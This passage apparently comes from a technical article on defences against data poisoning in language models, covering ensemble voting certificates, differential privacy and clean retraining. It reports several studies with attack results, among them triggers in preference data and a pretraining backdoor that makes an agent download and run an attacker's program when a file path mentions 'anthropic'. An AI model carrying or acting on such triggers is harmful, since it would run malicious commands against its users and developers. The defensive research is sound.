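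Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate also protects against backdoors. The ensemble votes on an input with a trigger as it does on any other input. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the certificate for that input in advance. But the votes are available each time the ensemble answers, so the system could require human approval whenever the winning answer's lead is small.

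### Votes and medians

If there are only two possible answers, coded as 0 and 1, the majority vote is the median of the votes. Its breakdown point is half of the models, not half of the examples. The proof allows for a single bad example taking over a whole shard, so 250 bad examples, or 0.5% of a 50,000-example dataset, might control half of 500 models. One advantage of the vote is that the winning answer doesn't change until its lead is gone, whereas the median of ordinary measurements shifts a little when a few values are bad.

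In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a trimmed mean instead of a vote to obtain certificates. Their classifiers learn each class of image or graph from a few labelled examples. To score a new image against a class, the method measures its distance from each of the class's examples, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. A few bad examples can move this average only within limits the developer can calculate. On one image benchmark, 92% of the answers were both correct and certified against three poisoned examples. The method avoids splitting the data, but it needs a short list of classes to score, which open-ended text doesn't provide.

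### How many shards a dataset can support

No certificate can exceed half the number of shards. More shards allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data. The table shows how this affected Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST, with 60,000 images) and small photographs (CIFAR-10, with 50,000). The last column gives the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

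| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of a single shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

Digits are easy to learn from a few images, so the vote was still accurate with 3,000 shards. For the photographs, smaller shards reduced both accuracy and the median certificate.

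Wang and Feizi estimate the number of shards a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a task takes 10,000 examples to learn, the nine million examples in the Amazon set could support about 900 shards, and no certificate could exceed 450. Other methods may not do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions take n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the method. If the conjecture is true and each shard model learns as efficiently as possible, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

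Fine-tuning has an advantage here because a pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples. Levine and Feizi saw a similar effect in a version of the method for attackers who can only change labels. Every model first learned visual features from all the images without their labels, then trained on the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 89%.

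The usual proof assumes that one bad example can change a shard model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels must be swapped to change each model's vote. Suppose that ten models agree and each needs 40 swapped labels to change its vote. An attacker must then swap at least 200 labels to change five votes, whereas the usual proof assumes that five swaps could be enough. On CIFAR-10, this method certified robustness to up to 26.5% more swapped labels with ten shards than the usual method did with 1,000. However, the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and covers only changes to labels.

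### Voting on text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the certificates to text. All the models vote on the first token. They then receive the prompt with the winning token added, vote on the second token, and so on.

The certificate for each token assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same. If an attacker changes the third token, the models have a different text to continue, and the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. The certificate for a whole passage is therefore the smallest of its tokens' certificates. If three tokens have certificates of 169, 30 and 200, the passage has a certificate of 30. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which takes fewer rounds, but they may then split their votes between slightly different wordings.

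Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that no token can change, from validity, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. Of 500 models, 200 begin their answer with "No", 190 with "Never" and 110 with "Don't". "No" leads by only 10 votes, so the certificate for stability is 4. But all three answers are safe, and the developer cares only about preventing "Yes", which has no votes.

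Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker would need to change to make "Yes" win. The most efficient attack takes votes from whichever answer is ahead. The first ten changes bring "No" down to 190, level with "Never". The attacker then takes votes from both equally. After 130 changes, "No", "Never" and "Yes" have 130 votes each, so the attacker needs at least 130 examples even if ties go in their favour. For a longer harmful sentence, the algorithm checks each token assuming that the attacker has already forced all the earlier ones.

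Validity certificates require the developer to name the harmful outputs beforehand, so a certificate against "Yes" doesn't rule out "It's perfectly safe". The method is easier to apply when the list of possible outputs is short, such as when a model chooses between software tools.

### Five hundred models for one tool call

Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on 50,000 examples of tool calls, in which a model receives a request and has to call the right program. They divided the examples into 500 shards of 100 and, on each shard, fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. For the certificates, they counted any other valid tool call as harmful.

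For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different tool call. This is almost the largest certificate possible with 500 models, and it is more than the number of poisoned examples that created backdoors in many of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. In practice, an attacker would probably need far more than 249, since one bad example in a shard of 100 will rarely control the model trained on that shard.

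The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the effect of splitting the data on accuracy is unknown. Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU, because each example is used only once per pass, as in ordinary training. But answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, since the GPU had to run the models one after another. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, because the models could share the other layers, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

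### Preference data

The certificates were much smaller for preference data. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into 20 shards and trained three small models with DPO. With 20 votes, no certificate can exceed nine changes. The table gives the range across the three models for the basic version of each method. The harmful reply is the less safe response recorded in the dataset.

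| | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose first token cannot change | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Prompts whose first token cannot become that of the harmful reply | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average number of tokens that cannot change | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Average number of tokens before the harmful reply becomes possible | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

With a run-off between the two leading tokens, the share of first tokens that were stable under nine changes rose to between 42% and 62%. A guarantee against nine changes is still of limited use, because the DPO attack described earlier used about 212 swapped pairs.

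Ghitu and Wicker also tested an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. The attacker added the question "What do you think?" to prompts and changed the preferred responses to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. No certificate applies at this level of poisoning, since every shard contains poisoned examples, but the attack success rate still fell in every comparison. At the higher of two randomness settings, it fell on average from 37% to 3% for OLMo-1B, from 8% to 1% for Gemma2-2B and from 29% to 2% for Qwen1.5-4B.

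Voting may not be the only reason for the improvement. The single model trained for 5,000 steps, while each shard model trained for only 250 and so processed far fewer poisoned pairs. A single model trained for 250 steps might also have learned the backdoor poorly. Testing one shard model on its own would show how much of the improvement came from the vote.

### What small shards fail to learn

A certificate doesn't mean the output is good. Five hundred untrained copies of the same model would always agree, so they would have the largest possible certificates without learning anything from the data. Ghitu and Wicker saw a milder form of this in the preference experiments, where later parts of the answers had larger certificates than earlier parts because the models often defaulted to the same standard refusal. They report that the problem is worse when each shard has little data.

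Partition and vote also suppresses useful behaviour that only a few examples teach. If an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to alter an output, removing any 248 examples can't alter it, however valuable they are. If a developer randomly divided the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, which includes 290 prompts about the model's identity, into 500 shards, about 56% of the models would be trained on none of those prompts. The ensemble might then give the wrong name when a user asked who it was.

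The developer could put all the identity prompts in one shard, but the model trained on that shard would have only one vote. It would be better to write a system prompt that states the model's name, or to train every model on a small set of examples that the developer wrote and trusts. The certificate doesn't cover these shared examples, because a bad one could affect all the votes. The same problem affects any rare skill.

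### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example on a single model. Researchers developed it to prevent models from revealing personal data, but Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that it also limits poisoning. The training procedure M has to be random. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible models, such as those with a planted behaviour. The procedure is differentially private if

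P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The number β is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. (The usual symbol is ε, but ε here stands for the contamination fraction.) The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails.

If an attacker changes k examples, applying the definition k times gives the group-privacy formula:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kβ) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ · (e^(kβ) − 1)/(e^β − 1).

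The last term is easy to get wrong. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) corrects several results in which a simpler version of the term was missing a factor of k.

The protection weakens exponentially as k grows. Suppose that β = 1, δ is negligible and training on clean data produces the planted behaviour with a probability of one in a million. With five poisoned examples, the probability is at most 0.015%, and with ten it is at most 2.2%. With fourteen, the bound exceeds 100% and offers no protection. Reducing the budget β to 0.1 would keep the bound below 100% for up to 138 examples, but a smaller budget requires more noise in training and usually makes the model less accurate.

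The standard method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients at every training step. *Amulet* (2025) reports a test on a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained to classify film reviews from 67,349 examples. The attacker inserted a rare token as the trigger and changed the labels. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

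| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Privacy budget of 8 | Privacy budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training stopped the attack with 67 poisoned examples but made almost no difference with 3,367. It reduced accuracy on clean reviews by up to 2.0 percentage points with a budget of 8 and up to 7.6 with a budget of 1. *Amulet* attributes the pattern to group privacy, since many poisoned examples together can push the model in one direction even if each has little influence. The formula predicts that protection fades as k grows, but it can't explain the success at 67. Even with β = 1, the factor e^(kβ) is about 10²⁹ for 67 examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The protection must come from how shortened gradients and noise affect this particular attack, and a different attack might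 be more effective. Ma and colleagues also found that their attacks on simpler models achieved less than the theory allows.

Private training can reduce performance much more when the model has to learn a new ability during fine-tuning. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), which concerns a different kind of attack, reports that private training with a privacy budget of 4 eliminated more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning in such cases. Classifying film reviews is probably an easy case, because a model already learns much about favourable and unfavourable language in pretraining.

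### Further clean training

Further training on clean data can also sometimes erase what the poison taught. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, or 90 of them, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Subsequent DPO training on clean preference data deactivated the backdoor, and the model then behaved much the same with and without the trigger. This may have worked because the preference pairs, which came from Anthropic's harmlessness set, trained the model directly against the planted behaviour.

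Clean training was much less effective in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and other institutions. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, using three more stages of training on clean data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic".

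The largest model, with four billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before supervised fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor began to work once fine-tuning on clean data taught the model that format.

In these percentages, an attack counts as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. If every request were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%. An attacker can still do serious damage at that rate, since an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

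The backdoor was much weaker under other conditions. With an unusual string of characters as the trigger, the final success rate was 10.5%. Writing the poisoned documents in a different way reduced the rate to 3.2% for the file paths and zero for the unusual string. The rate also depended on model size. With the file-path trigger, it was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. The attack used around half a million poisoned documents. With only 2,500 documents and the unusual string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

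Neither voting nor private fine-tuning would help against a backdoor of this kind, because both limit only the influence of the fine-tuning data. If all 500 shard models start from the same poisoned base model, they may all vote for the malicious command, giving it the largest possible certificate. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. For example, the developer can restrict what the agent is allowed to do or require a person to approve risky operations. These checks don't depend on knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned documents, because the agent must issue the command before it can do any damage.
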